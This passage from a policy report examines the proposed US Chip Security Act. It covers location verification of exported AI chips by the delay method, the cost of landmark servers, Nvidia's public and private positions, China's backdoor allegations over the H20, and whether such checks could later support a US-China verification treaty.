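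In Tavenner's October interview, Feldgoise said the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. This result depends on the team's assumptions about costs and evasion, and no one has yet used the delay method at the scale the Act would require. According to the team's report, location checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have not taken seriously enough. The team expects the checks to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise said no one can know how much smuggling they would deter.

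CSET therefore recommends using the delay method on every chip and sending inspectors to the sites where it raises doubts. Regulators would first let companies use any suitable method, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. A single organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. An independent body certified by the Commerce Department would run the landmark servers, because a chipmaker that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

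The equipment looks affordable. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates 100 to 500 landmark servers would be needed at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year altogether, and that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google, and renting would avoid the need to build new ones. CSET is more guarded and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

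### What the industry says in public and in private

Chip companies have opposed the Act from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking the House committee for a full feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that prototypes already work on H100s and that Nvidia has called software for checking location technically feasible. It also objected that the trade groups demand proof that the technology works at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

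Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical measures with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. The account rests on one supporter of the bill, but it is plausible because Nvidia already sells chips with the necessary keys and has written its own location software.

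Nvidia announced this software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring chips across data centres. It uses server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the software could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly and called the diversion of chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power.

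Nvidia changed its position on 30 November, the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs. The Commerce Department would use the records in its audits. Nvidia has not given a start date, and the tool remains optional for everyone else. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Smugglers are also unlikely to install it voluntarily, so its value depends on what Nvidia does when a buyer's chips do not appear in the records.

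Security is a more serious objection than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the locations of chips in sensitive American facilities, or disable the chips. The location risk is real but limited if the system reveals only a rough area. The risk of chips being disabled depends on whether the software can switch them off, which would make it a valuable target, or only signs a number, which gives an attacker little to work with.

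### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to sell in China under American export limits. According to Transformer, the proposed tracking law appears to have fuelled their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. It also argued that nobody should build them in, because hackers could exploit any hidden control.

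The delay method needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but Chinese regulators had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, as well as rules to track them. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays an August Reuters report that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Nvidia also could not easily prove its denial, because outsiders cannot fully check its firmware or circuits.

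The June 2026 text only partly addresses this fear. It states that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the chip, but it does not ban a kill switch. The department would also have to study methods of preventing unauthorised use. Foster says he will propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced GPUs to have a valid licence before they could connect. His proposal resembles the licensing designs that researchers have proposed for treaties.

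The effect of the backdoor allegations on Nvidia's H20 sales is hard to isolate, because Washington was relaxing its controls on some Nvidia chips during the same period and China was expanding its own production. Nvidia's main worry was commercial, according to Transformer. Foreign customers may buy elsewhere if they fear that its chips contain a backdoor or a tracker. Nvidia therefore has a reason to resist tracking even if the technology is harmless, and China has a reason to encourage the fear, since Huawei would gain.

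### From an export control to an agreement

The strongest reason to think that location checks could later serve a treaty is that the method favours neither side. A Chinese server could time an American chip as easily as the reverse. The messages are short and have a fixed purpose, so a prover could record every one and limit how much information left the building. An export control would also lead to the development of things a treaty would need, such as secure firmware, landmark servers and procedures for chips that stop answering. Rehman points out that the Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of each exported chip, and wants this record to be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty. Baker's finding that strong nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones also gives some hope that location checks could develop into treaty verification.

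However, those weaker nuclear systems came from agreements, while the Chip Security Act is meant to keep chips away from China, the state that would have to cooperate. It would also come to a final vote in Congress in the same package as the AI Overwatch Act, which Faisal reports would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the package in July. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably question whether a system built to enforce a ban on China can be trusted to treat China as an equal. The American use of inspection teams in Iraq showed that using verification for another purpose makes the next inspection harder to accept.

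The two uses would also need different arrangements:

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Agreement between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported American AI chips | Both sides' chips, including those in the United States and those made by Huawei |
| A chip found in China | Possible evidence of smuggling | Normal, if China has declared it |
| Landmark servers | Trusted by the Commerce Department | Trusted by both governments |
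| A chip that fails its check | A possible report to the Commerce Department | A joint procedure for explanations and inspections |

The two governments could keep much of the hardware and software after these changes, but they would need different institutions. Both would have to inspect the firmware, and each would want its own landmark servers or a neutral operator. CSET's proposal for an independent operator is a start, but an operator certified only by the United States would not satisfy China. The exemption for chips in the United States would have to end. The treaty would also need to ban remote shutdown through the location software, because a promise from the chipmaker would not be enough.

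Location checks would also work only for registered chips. Smuggled chips already in China would be especially hard to register, because their owners would have to admit to the smuggling. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date might solve this, but the United States would have to accept the result of the smuggling that the Chip Security Act is meant to stop.
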